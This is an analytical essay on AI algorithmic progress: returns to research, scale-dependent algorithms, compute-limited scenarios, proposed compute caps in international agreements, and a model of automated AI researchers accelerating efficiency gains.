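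As a check, Ho compares two models trained with about the same compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (2025) does much better than GPT-3 (2020) on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which implies progress of two- to fivefold a year. Ho still guesses tenfold a year once post-training is included, but finds the consequences hard to believe. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so a tenfold rate would make the later model's methods about a million times as efficient, even though the two designs are fairly similar. Ho thinks better data and scale-dependent algorithms both help explain the gap, but isn't convinced that they explain all of it.

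Ho also argues that existing estimates of r credit research with some gains that came from larger training runs. Correcting this would lower r, while assuming a faster rate of progress would raise it.

### The return to research at different scales

One possible correction is to calculate r separately for small and large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues read the 2025 version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues as showing pretraining progress of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. If research inputs grew threefold a year, then:

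r at small scale = ln 1.5 / ln 3 = 0.37

r at frontier scale = ln 2.5 / ln 3 = 0.83

With r = 0.37, doubling research effort raises efficiency by 29%, and doubling efficiency takes 6.5 times the effort. With r = 0.83, which is also the estimate for the chess engine Stockfish, doubling efficiency takes 2.3 times the effort.

The current version of the study implies lower values. Its total gain of 3,360-fold at the typical run size of 2023 equals 2.1-fold a year, or r = 0.68. At 10^16 FLOP, it suggests a gain of perhaps 20-fold in ten years, which is 1.35-fold a year, or r = 0.27. These totals leave out better data and tokenisers. Adding them at the highest values in the study raises the gains to about 2.4-fold and 1.6-fold a year, close to the figures that Cunningham and colleagues use.

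Each of these values of r is calculated as if the growth in the whole field's research effort went toward gains at one scale. This may be misleading for small runs, because the leading companies wanted algorithms for large runs and had little reason to look for anything else. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that algorithms may favour large runs because companies kept making their runs larger. If compute were limited for a long time, researchers might instead look for methods that get more out of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent.

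How much this matters depends on how fast research on small-run algorithms grew. If it was always a tenth of all research, it also grew threefold a year, and r is still 0.37. The estimate is too low only if research on small runs grew more slowly than the rest, which is plausible because the companies' budgets grew so quickly. With twofold annual growth, r would be 0.58, and with 1.5-fold growth it would be 1. But small runs surely also benefited from ideas that researchers found while working on large ones, so those values are too high.

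Like the uncorrected estimates of r, these use input growth from recent years and efficiency growth from a longer period. If inputs only doubled each year between 2012 and 2023, r would be 0.58 at small scale and 1.3 at the frontier. Faster input growth would lower both values.

Even with the right inputs, these values describe past research and don't predict the gain from the next discovery, because much of the gain at either scale came from the one-time switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

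## Do discoveries need large experiments?

Small experiments may be enough to find an algorithm that helps only in large training runs. A laboratory whose stock of chips has stopped growing can still use such algorithms in training runs of the size it already does. But if researchers need near-frontier experiments to find or confirm them, as Whitfill and Wu assume in their second research function, the laboratory can test only a few ideas a year, however many people it employs.

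### Predicting large runs from small ones

Suppose the part of the loss above its floor falls with compute C as C^(−0.06) for an old algorithm and as C^(−0.08) for a new one, and the two algorithms do equally well at 10^19 FLOP.

| Training compute (FLOP) | New algorithm's loss above the floor, compared with the old one's | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 15% higher | 0.18 |
| 10^17 | 10% higher | 0.32 |
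| 10^18 | 5% higher | 0.56 |
| 10^19 | Equal | 1 |
| 10^23 | 17% lower | 10 |

A researcher who can train only the three smallest sizes finds that the new algorithm does worse at all three. But the gap shrinks by about five percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute. From this trend, the researcher can predict that the curves will cross near 10^19 FLOP and that the new algorithm will cut compute by 90% at 10^23 FLOP. Training both algorithms at all three sizes takes about 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP, or about 1/45,000 of the compute for one run at 10^23 FLOP.

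Small measurement errors can change the prediction considerably. If the relative loss is off by 1% in opposite directions at 10^16 and 10^18 FLOP, the predicted gain at 10^23 becomes about 5 or 18 instead of 10. The prediction is still accurate enough to justify a larger test, though perhaps not to replace it.

Extrapolating from small runs fails if the curves bend, or if the small runs show nothing, as can happen with reinforcement learning on hard problems. It has also misled the whole field before, as with Kaplan's rule.

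### The Chicago study

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab), classified seven published advances as compute-independent or compute-dependent and estimated the gain from each. Compute-independent advances help equally at any scale, while compute-dependent ones help a lot at high compute but do little or even cause harm at low compute.

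They then tested five of the seven on small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They trained each model for 50,000 steps. The gain is the number of steps the unmodified model took to reach a given loss, divided by the number the modified model took.

| Advance | Classification | Gain estimated from earlier papers | Measured gain, 50 million parameters | Measured gain, 110 million parameters |
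|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20 to 50 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7 to 11 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 4.8 to 7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |

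The two compute-dependent advances made the smaller model worse and made little difference to the larger one, as the classification predicts. However, these gain figures are hard to reconcile with the published losses. With either advance, the larger model ended with a lower loss than the unmodified version, which by the study's own definition means a gain of at least 1.

The compute-independent advances didn't fit the definition either. Together, the three gave a gain of 3.5 in the smaller model and only 1.8 in the larger one. However, two model sizes that differ by about a factor of two can't establish a trend in either direction, and the test didn't include the largest advances, the Transformer and mixture of experts.

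Sanderson and colleagues conclude that the most valuable advances tend to be compute-dependent, and that limits on hardware would slow progress without stopping it. They also write that researchers may often first identify compute-dependent advances in small experiments. Josephson, a co-author, claims in his essay about the study that discovery takes large experiments, but the study itself doesn't include that claim.

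The study's evidence on the Transformer counts against Josephson's stronger claim. The smaller of the two original Transformers was trained with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP and performed as well as a translation model trained with 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP. This more than twentyfold reduction in training compute was therefore visible in a run that a single H100 could finish in a few hours.

A reader replying to a cross-post of Josephson's essay made the same objection more broadly. The original papers on the Transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention all relied on runs of about 10^19 FLOP, about seven orders of magnitude less than frontier runs in 2025. The reader argued that the important question is whether small experiments can predict which ideas will work at scale, and that the Chicago experiments did not test this.

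Multi-query attention is an example of an easy prediction, because anyone can calculate the saving on paper. It reduces the memory a model needs while generating text by a factor equal to the number of attention heads, and this matters more in large models with long contexts. The reader also conceded that these three advances are unrepresentative, because a single large improvement is easier to spot at small scale than a modest one.

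Josephson's essay partly anticipates the objection by noting that the "small" experiments at leading laboratories are now large by older standards. A hundred H100s running for a week at 40% of peak speed perform about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, over 7,000 times the compute of that small Transformer. Experiments of this size may reveal most compute-dependent advances without a frontier run. But the claim that discovery needs experiments of this size is weaker than the claim that it needs frontier-size ones, and a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could keep running the smaller ones.

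### What published innovations cost

More direct evidence comes from adding up the compute that researchers reported using. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the total FLOP of the experiments in each innovation's original paper. The experiments in the Transformer paper, for example, used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, including all variants.

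Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no FLOP. Most of these are faster ways to do the same mathematics, so checking that the result is as good doesn't require training a model. They can still require many chips for a short time. One method for splitting a model across chips was tested on hardware with the peak speed of about 480 H100s.

Barnett also found that limiting each project to the compute used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would limiting its hardware to eight H100s. Barnett concludes that such limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

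That conclusion is less reassuring for the future because, among the catalogued innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the amount grew 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). A cap of 10^22 FLOP would have allowed 24 of the 36 innovations, but only one of the eight from 2024. If the trend continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will use about 10^24 FLOP.

Compute per innovation rose along with the hardware available, but this doesn't prove that researchers needed more compute, because people with more chips tend to run larger experiments. Barnett expects that if compute were scarce, researchers would test at smaller scale and stop unpromising runs earlier.

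The catalogue also leaves out the compute used for failed experiments, for the earlier work that an innovation builds on, and for most later tests at larger scale. It excludes innovations that companies kept secret, which may have needed different amounts of compute. It counts every innovation equally, so half of the innovations may represent far more or far less than half of the progress.

If the compute used in experiments grew 2.5-fold a year while the compute used in leading training runs grew 4.5-fold, experiment compute fell relative to frontier compute by a factor of about 19 over five years. That would mean published innovations didn't require a fixed fraction of frontier compute, although the unpublished tests that companies ran before adopting them might have.

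The MIT account attributes most algorithmic progress to two scale-dependent changes, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule. Barnett estimates that the experiments behind the Chinchilla rule used about 10^23 FLOP, about 2,600 times as much as those behind the Transformer. The Transformer's advantage was already large in small runs. The Chinchilla rule gives almost no benefit at around 10^19 FLOP, so researchers needed either larger runs or very precise measurements to establish it.

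### Scale in place of judgement

Larger runs can also make a good idea easier to notice. Researchers usually compare a rough first version of a new method with an old method that others have spent years tuning. Forethought argues that if a new algorithm's advantage grows with scale, even a clumsy version will beat the old method in a large enough run. In its illustration, a badly built Transformer today might be only 100 times as efficient as an LSTM instead of 1,000 times, which would still be too large a gain to overlook.

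The size of an experiment can determine whether researchers pursue a modest idea. By the formula of Tian and colleagues, a good mixture-of-experts model is worth 2.9 times its compute at 10^18 FLOP and 7.2 times at 10^22. If a first attempt wastes two thirds of its compute, the measured gain at 10^18 FLOP is a factor of 0.97, and the researcher would probably drop the idea. At 10^22 the gain is a factor of 2.4, so the idea looks worth pursuing.

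Growing hardware may therefore have replaced some of what researchers call taste, the ability to tell which ideas deserve more work. If so, part of the past return to research came from running larger experiments, which made each researcher's choices more reliable, and not only from running more of them. Nobody has measured this effect. Small runs have the advantage that a researcher can repeat them many times and average out the noise, but repetition doesn't help when a new method looks worse only because it is badly tuned.

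Small experiments can also make a bad idea look good. According to Forethought's summary, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that filtering training data helps small runs, but that with enough compute, not filtering works best.

One likely reason is that a filter leaves less text to train on. If the web supplies 10 trillion tokens and a filter keeps the best tenth, 1 trillion remain. A training run of 200 billion tokens then uses only good text and never repeats any. A run of 15 trillion tokens would go through the same text 15 times, and the model might learn more from the text the filter removed than from that much repetition.

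This makes tests at modest budgets hard to interpret. *TBDFiltering* (2026), for example, describes a filter that improved the performance of Gemma 3 models on eight tasks after they trained on 172 billion tokens. That result doesn't show whether the filter would help a run with many times as much data. Researchers could imitate the shortage with little compute by shrinking the pool of text along with the training run, but they would have to suspect the problem first.

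### Cheap search by AI agents

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, shows how much small experiments can achieve. Contributors try to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100s. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. An 85-second run uses roughly 3 × 10^17 FLOP, less than a billionth of the compute in the largest training runs. According to an earlier METR note (2026), AI agents received credit for four recent records.

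METR's *Expenditure Horizon* (2026) compares what people and AI agents achieve there for the same money. In interviews, two prolific contributors estimated that six of their records took 142 hours of work and saved 9.8% of training time in total. METR used these interviews and an AI model's estimates for the other records to put the human cost at about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% speed-up. This excludes the contributors' spending on chips, which was small. One contributor said that the bottleneck was ideas, not compute.

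The $2,500 figure is for original work. Early in the competition, when contributors mostly imported known techniques, a 1% speed-up cost about $200. The cost of original work has since stayed surprisingly steady while training time roughly halved. METR doubts that the cost would stay steady over a wider range, and regards all its estimates of human effort as very uncertain.

METR then gave agents based on six AI models up to $10,000 each and access to 32 H100s, and had them start from the record of March 2026. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which its total speed-up equals the speed-up that the same money would buy in human labour. The horizon was zero for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, whose apparent gains were noise. It ranged from $600 to $3,300 for the other four.

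The agents' early gains were cheap, but returns then fell quickly. METR also calculated horizons for human costs of $1,000 and $10,000 per 1%, which show how each agent progressed as spending rose. GPT-5.5 had gained about 0.16% after spending $160, 0.92% after $2,300 and 0.94% after $9,400, so the last $7,000 added almost nothing. The best agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1.5% in total.

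Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, partly because METR gave the agents constant access to more chips than they used well. Using the chips better would make the same gains cheaper, but METR doubts it would make them much larger. The agents mostly adjusted numerical settings. The speedrun's maintainer judged about 70% of their ideas good enough to accept, but thought such changes were less useful for other models than those people usually contribute.

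Ideas from the speedrun can transfer to much larger models, as the Muon optimiser did. But METR did not test whether any of the agents' improvements work at larger scale. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran similar tests on 18 models for up to eight days each, and says it is not strongly convinced that methods from such speedruns would carry over to real training.

Checking a result is also far cheaper in the speedrun than at the frontier. METR repeated promising runs at least 40 times to separate real gains from noise. At $3 per chip-hour, 40 runs of 85 seconds on eight H100s cost about $23. METR notes that a new pretraining algorithm's effect on a frontier model may not be clear until a company has spent millions of dollars on training. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to speed up work that is cheap to check, such as making models run faster, more than it speeds up work on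 new architectures.

The competition also selects against some of the algorithms that matter most at scale, because a change counts only if it makes the small model train faster. The hypothetical algorithm that cuts compute by 90% at 10^23 FLOP would take more than twice as long as the old one at speedrun scale, so an agent trying to set a record would discard it.

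## Flat hardware with human researchers

If the world's stock of AI chips stopped growing, researchers could no longer increase the number of experiments they run each year. The algorithms they found would also stop gaining value from larger training runs. Nobody has seen either effect, because the number of chips has multiplied throughout the period with good data. Past growth rates still give a rough idea of how large the effects would be if humans kept doing the research.

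A complete stop in hardware growth is an extreme case, but a slowdown is plausible. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) argues that larger expansions of computing capacity take longer to complete, and that uncertainty about returns keeps investors from paying for one enormous expansion. Training runs could still grow fivefold a year for another year or two if companies gave them a larger share of their chips. Final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, so on the same chips they could grow at most tenfold. At fivefold a year, that would take 17 months and leave no chips for experiments.

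### When every input stops growing

Suppose research effort has tripled every year for a long time and then stays flat, with the same people and the same chips. All past research then equals 0.91 years of work at the current rate. Total research used to double every 0.63 years, but the next three doublings take 0.9, 1.8 and 3.6 years, because each requires as much work as all the research before it.

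If doubling the stock doubles efficiency (r = 1) and researchers don't duplicate each other's work (λ = 1), efficiency grows 2.1-fold in the first year after the freeze, 1.5-fold in the second and 1.2-fold in the fifth. Growth slows gradually at first because researchers are still working at the highest rate ever reached.

### When only the staff grows

A company that can't get more chips can still hire. Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI put the log growth rate of staff at 0.85 a year (2.3-fold), the weight of compute at 0.67 and r at 0.96. With people and compute combined in a Cobb–Douglas function and compute held flat, the arithmetic is:

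growth of research effort = 0.67 × 0 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 0.28

growth of efficiency = 0.96 × 0.28 = 0.27, or 1.3-fold a year

Efficiency growth takes years to settle at that rate. The table shows efficiency as a multiple of its level on the day the hardware base stops growing, calculated from the Jones equation with the same figures and λ = 1.

| Years since chips stopped growing | Threefold growth continues | Only staff grows | Nothing grows |
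|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 9 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 243 | 12 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 59,000 | 55 | 11 |

The long-run rate of efficiency growth depends little on the exact value of r. The log growth rate of research effort falls to 24% of its old value (from 1.15 to 0.28), and that of efficiency falls in the same proportion. If efficiency has been growing tenfold a year rather than threefold, its growth would settle at about 1.75-fold a year. With threefold past growth, Ho and Whitfill's range for the weight of compute, 0.59 to 0.75, gives long-run growth of 1.4-fold to 1.2-fold a year.

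Better algorithms let researchers run experiments with less compute. They did so in the past too, so the measured r already includes this effect, and it does not provide an additional offset for the lack of hardware growth. Counting it separately would raise the estimate of past research effort and lower r, and with a Cobb–Douglas function the two changes cancel exactly.

Hiring can't continue at this pace, because staff that grows 2.3-fold a year is almost 5,000 times as large after ten years. If staff grew by 20% a year, efficiency growth would settle at about 6% a year. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) expects more investment in algorithms to compensate partly for limits on compute. On Ho and Whitfill's figures, hiring could compensate for only a small part, because maintaining threefold annual efficiency growth without new chips would require staff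 to grow about 33-fold a year.

The Cobb–Douglas function may also overstate the benefit of hiring, because it lets research effort rise without limit as researchers are added, even if compute is fixed. If people and compute are instead complements, effort approaches a ceiling. Efficiency growth then slows much as it does when neither input grows, though from a higher level of effort.

Allowing for duplicated work, however, raises the estimated gain. If λ is 0.5 and r is still 0.96, the ten-year gain with everything frozen is about 39-fold instead of 11-fold, and with growing staff it is about 150-fold instead of 55-fold. In this case, past researchers would have wasted much of their effort by doing so much at once, and a slower pace would waste less. Even a 150-fold gain is far below the 59,000-fold of the old trend.

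### Delays in AI time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues worked out what slower compute growth would mean for AI time horizons, the length of software task that a model can complete. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithmic efficiency follows the Jones equation with experimental compute as the only input. If training compute and experimental compute grow at the same rate, then:

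growth of time horizon = k × (1 + r) × growth of compute

Here k is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. Compute appears in the equation twice because more chips allow both larger training runs and better algorithms. If r is close to 1, larger runs and better algorithms each account for about half of the growth in the time horizon. Both depend on compute, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon.

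This requires k to stay constant. Compute and time horizons both grew steadily between 2019 and 2025, which is consistent with a constant k. As a check, Whitfill and colleagues returned to the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, from which they had estimated k. A single value of k explained about 91% of the variation within these families, and 95% once they adjusted for how well each developer had balanced model size and data. But the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models.

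Whitfill and colleagues based the forecast on OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025. The projected compute grows at nearly the old rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. They extended the 2029–2030 growth rate into later years and assumed that operations per dollar keep improving as before.

In this scenario, AI systems reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Delays are longer for longer horizons and higher reliability because AI systems reach those milestones later, so more of the progress happens in the slow period. If k falls as compute grows, the delays are longer still. In a version of the model that allows for this, a one-week horizon at 50% reliability is delayed by seven years instead of two.

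The forecast's dates already look too late, because it uses the seven-month doubling time of 2019 to 2025, whereas METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. By the forecast's logic, faster progress before 2028 also shortens the delays, and a one-month horizon might arrive before compute growth slows. The conclusion that a slowdown delays distant milestones most doesn't depend on the dates.

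The model leaves out labour, so it also excludes an explosion driven by automated researchers. Whitfill and colleagues checked how much including human labour would change the result and found that halving compute growth would then cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. They gave labour a weight of 0.67 and compute 0.33, but their source, Ho and Whitfill, gives labour 0.33 and compute 0.67. With the source's weights, the cut would be closer to 50%.

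Their equation suits a slowdown better than a complete stop, because it describes the rate at which progress eventually settles. With zero growth in compute, that rate is zero. Before progress reached that rate, efficiency would still rise 11-fold in ten years with everything frozen, by the calculation above. Using their estimate of 0.454 for k, that gain would triple the time horizon, which took about a year at the 2019–2025 pace.

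### What new algorithms would be worth

All of these calculations assume that doubling efficiency is as useful on fixed hardware as on growing hardware. It is less useful on fixed hardware if algorithms favour large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme model of this, in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Suppose A is 25 and T is 100 when the hardware stops growing.

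| Stage | T | A | Capability if A × T | Capability if min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips stop growing | 100 | 25 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| A doubles twice | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| A doubles twice more | 100 | 400 | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| Chips grow fourfold | 400 | 400 | 160,000 | 160,000 |

Once A passes 100, better algorithms add nothing, and capability stays at T², or 10,000. But when the company gets four times the compute, capability rises 16-fold, because the company can now use algorithms it already had. In this model, a long period of flat hardware could hide a lot of algorithmic progress and end with a jump in capability.

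The model also shows how past data could mislead. If A had always been above T, capability would have equalled T², and an analyst who divided capability by T would have found that "algorithmic efficiency" rose exactly as fast as compute. This measured progress would end when training runs stopped growing, even if researchers kept finding better algorithms.

The real relationship is less extreme, because small training runs have also become more efficient. In Forethought's comparison, based on the first version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, efficiency between 2017 and 2025 doubled about every 13 months when runs were fixed at 10^18 FLOP, and every seven months when runs grew.

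The 13-month figure holds only the size of the training run fixed. Research effort kept growing during those years, so the figure is not a forecast for flat hardware. It also depends heavily on the size chosen. At 10^24 FLOP, the same calculation would give a gain of more than 21,400-fold, a faster pace than the seven-month trend, because the Transformer's lead over the older LSTM is much larger at that size.

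Nearly all of that gain comes from the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, and a developer who already uses both can't gain from them again. The other changes in the study together give about a 2.6-fold gain, or about 13-fold if better data contributes a further factor of 3 and better tokenisers a factor of 1.68. A 13-fold gain over eight years is a doubling every 26 months, or 1.4-fold a year.

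Slower research would reduce this further. If only staff grows, and research effort therefore grows at 24% of its old log rate, the 1.4-fold annual gain falls to about 8% a year. Starting from the 13-month doubling time instead gives 17% a year. Both estimates are well below the 1.3-fold a year that comes from ignoring scale. Both cover only pretraining, and the lower one also assumes that nobody invents anything as important as the Transformer again.

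### Research aimed at fixed hardware

Past research may be a poor guide to what people would discover on fixed hardware, because it wasn't aimed at finding algorithms suited to that hardware. Cunningham and colleagues raise this objection to their own model. They imagine a world in which researchers know exactly which architectures would lead to superintelligence but have too little compute to use them. We don't live in that world partly because researchers short of compute have no incentive to look for such architectures and couldn't confirm that they work. A long-term limit on compute would likewise steer research towards training runs that fit within it, an example of what economists call directed technical change.

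Redirecting research could produce a burst of progress. Suppose a tenth of all past research went into getting more out of training runs of a fixed size. That tenth equals only about a month of work by the whole field at its current rate. If everyone switched to this kind of research, they would double the total done on it in a month and increase it eightfold in less than eight months. Afterwards, each doubling would again take twice as long as the last.

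The gain from the switch depends on r for this kind of research. At r = 1, an eightfold increase in the stock raises efficiency eightfold. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply an r of 0.37 for small training runs, and at that value the same increase raises efficiency only 2.2-fold. That value may be too low because researchers neglected small runs in the past.

The NanoGPT speedrun is some evidence for the optimistic view. Its contributors work on a single small model with fixed hardware, and in two years they cut its training time more than 20-fold, which is faster than the usual estimates of progress for the whole field. However, they started from a recipe with many known improvements still to add, and some of their gains came from using the chips better rather than from needing fewer operations. Academic groups are a less encouraging example, because they have worked with small budgets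 for years and the efficiency of small runs has still improved slowly.

A leading company whose hardware stopped growing could still train at the largest scale it had reached, though, where nobody had spent long looking for better algorithms. Forethought describes each increase in the size of training runs as opening a new pool of possible improvements. On this view, researchers who stop at 10^27 FLOP could find improvements that were useless or undetectable at 10^24, and nobody can tell from the earlier pools how large this one is. Scale dependence is therefore a reason both to lower estimates of progress on fixed hardware and to be less sure of them.

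### Limits on the size of training runs

Hardware could also stop helping because governments limit its use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of what DeepSeek-V3 used. The paper favors limiting what AI systems can do, but uses compute as an available proxy. For older models, which may already exceed the limit, it proposes a ban on post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Between 50 and 100 models above the 10^24 limit existed by mid-2025, and developers had published the weights of many of them, so it is too late to stop people from using those.

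The usual objection to a fixed limit on compute is that better algorithms erode it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that if efficiency triples every year, a model that took 10,000 H100 chips to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 in 2024. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of efficiency gains ranging from threefold to 60-fold a year. It warns that governments would have to keep lowering the limit, while dangerous training moved to clusters too small to monitor. If one consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, limits on compute would probably be unworkable.

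This is one reason the proposed agreement would also restrict research on algorithms, a restriction its drafters admit is controversial. Forethought argues that scale dependence weakens the case for such restrictions. Part of the threefold trend came from companies enlarging their training runs, which a limit would prevent. The limit would therefore stay effective longer than the trend suggests.

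If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a training run of 10^24 FLOP five years from now would match a run of 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP with today's algorithms. If it grows 1.4-fold a year, as it did when the gains from the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule are excluded, the run would match only about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. To keep developers from reaching the same level of capability, governments would have to lower the limit on training compute tenfold about every two years in the first case and about every seven years in the second.

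The highest estimates of efficiency growth also exaggerate the problem, because some of them measure progress in matching what existing models can already do, and distillation from larger models reduces the compute this takes. A hardware limit would prevent anyone from training new, larger models to distil from, although developers could still learn from those already published.

Several things could still erode the limit faster than 1.4-fold a year. A new architecture might be far better at 10^24 FLOP, and every developer would have a reason to look for one, since nobody could make progress by training larger models. The limit applies only to single training runs, so companies could keep expanding their research by buying more chips and running more experiments below it. Post-training methods, which the 1.4-fold figure leaves out, could also improve. Scale dependence makes restrictions on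 research less urgent, but they could still be reasonable as protection against a breakthrough.

Barnett concludes from the catalogue of past innovations that limits on compute are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it in rival countries. The MIT study *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* concludes that limits on compute may slow progress substantially. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because Barnett counts which ideas researchers could have developed with little compute, while the MIT study estimates how much compute those ideas save on training runs of different sizes. A country with few chips might discover or copy the same algorithms as its rivals and still gain less from them.

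AI 2040, a proposed plan for AI development, takes the opposite approach. It would let the largest training runs grow from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Forethought considers this slowdown harder to achieve than it sounds, because algorithms whose gains grow with scale are easier to notice in larger runs. Suppose an algorithm cuts the compute needed by a third at 10^26 FLOP, a 1.5-fold gain that researchers could miss if their first version is poorly tuned. If the gain grows as C^0.25, as in the earlier two-curve example, it reaches 47-fold at 10^32 FLOP. Even a careless test would then reveal it, so a government would have to stop people from trying the idea at all.

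## Automated researchers on fixed hardware

If AI systems did the research, better algorithms would also increase the number of researchers. An algorithm that halves the compute needed to run an AI system lets a company run twice as many copies on the same chips, and the larger workforce can look for the next improvement. Ideas still get harder to find, so progress speeds up only if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding them.

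The workforce could be large from the start, because training an AI system takes far more compute than running one copy of it. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought estimated in 2025 that the chips needed to train a leading model could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second. However, the first systems able to replace researchers might need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, and in that case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

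### More researchers against harder ideas

Eth and Davidson illustrate the feedback with an example in which each AI researcher writes one paper a month. A certain number of papers doubles efficiency, which doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run. The table compares a field where each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before with a field where it takes 1.5 times as many.

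| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers | Papers needed (tripling) | Months | Papers needed (rising by half) | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

If the number of papers needed to double efficiency triples with each doubling, each doubling takes 50% longer than the last and progress slows. If the number rises by only half, each doubling takes 25% less time than the last. With a first doubling of 2 months, the times add up to 2 / (1 − 0.75) = 8 months, at which point efficiency would become infinite. Eth and Davidson expect physical limits to slow progress before then, but they see no reason to think those limits lie just above the level of the first automated researchers.

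Progress keeps a steady pace if each doubling of efficiency takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, which corresponds to a return to research (r) of 1. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the total number of papers ever written also roughly triples with each doubling, so r = ln 2 / ln 3 = 0.63. If each takes 1.5 times as many, r = ln 2 / ln 1.5 = 1.7.

The Jones equation leads to the same condition. If AI systems do all the research, and research effort rises in proportion to efficiency, A can take the place of R:

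growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β = A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises with A if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. The paper-writing example assumes λ = 1, meaning that AI researchers never duplicate each other's work. With more duplication, at λ = 0.5 and the same r of 1.7, each doubling would still take less time than the last, but 13% less instead of 25%.

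Progress can also be very fast for a while when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson consider a case where r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency still rises about 30-fold in under a year.

### The hardware correction

So far, research effort has risen in proportion to the number of AI researchers, as if they needed no chips for experiments. The Cobb–Douglas function, R = E^s × L^(1−s), includes those chips. If experimental compute (E) is fixed and research labour (L) rises in proportion to A, research effort rises only as A^(1−s), and the Jones equation becomes:

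growth rate of A = constant × A^((1−s)λ − β)

Progress now accelerates only if:

(1 − s) × r > 1

Automated researchers run on chips that could otherwise run experiments, so a company has to divide its chips between the two. With a Cobb–Douglas function, the best division gives experiments a fixed share, s, of the chips at every level of efficiency. Competition for chips therefore reduces research effort by a constant factor but doesn't change the condition.

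If the hardware share s is two thirds, r has to be above 3. With the correction, Ho and Whitfill's estimate of r from OpenAI's staff and compute falls from 0.96 to 0.32. They apply the same correction to their estimates from numbers of published papers, and all of their central estimates are then below 1. Even the r of 2.1 that goes with tenfold yearly growth in efficiency falls to 0.70.

The result is much closer to the threshold if hardware has a smaller share and labour has grown more slowly. Suppose that research compute grew fourfold a year, labour 1.6-fold and efficiency 3.5-fold, and that s is 0.4. Then:

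growth of research effort = 0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln 1.6 = 0.84

r = ln 3.5 / 0.84 = 1.5

(1 − s) × r = 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.90

With fourfold growth in efficiency, the result would be 0.99, almost exactly at the threshold. These inputs are no better documented than Ho and Whitfill's. The largest disagreement is over s, which depends on how much companies spend on researchers and on experiments. Companies don't publish those figures.

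### How many researchers a doubling is worth

A doubling of algorithmic efficiency might not have the same effect as a doubling of the number of AI researchers. A company that can train a model with half the compute can also keep its compute the same and train a better model, and the better model may do better research as well as cheaper research. Let v be the number of times the AI workforce would have to double to match the benefit of one doubling of efficiency. The condition is then:

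v × (1 − s) × r > 1

If researchers become more numerous but not more capable, v is probably at most 1. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, uses the Chinchilla rule to estimate that a fourfold gain in training efficiency cuts the compute needed to run a model of given ability by a factor of two to four. This gives a v of 0.5 to 1.

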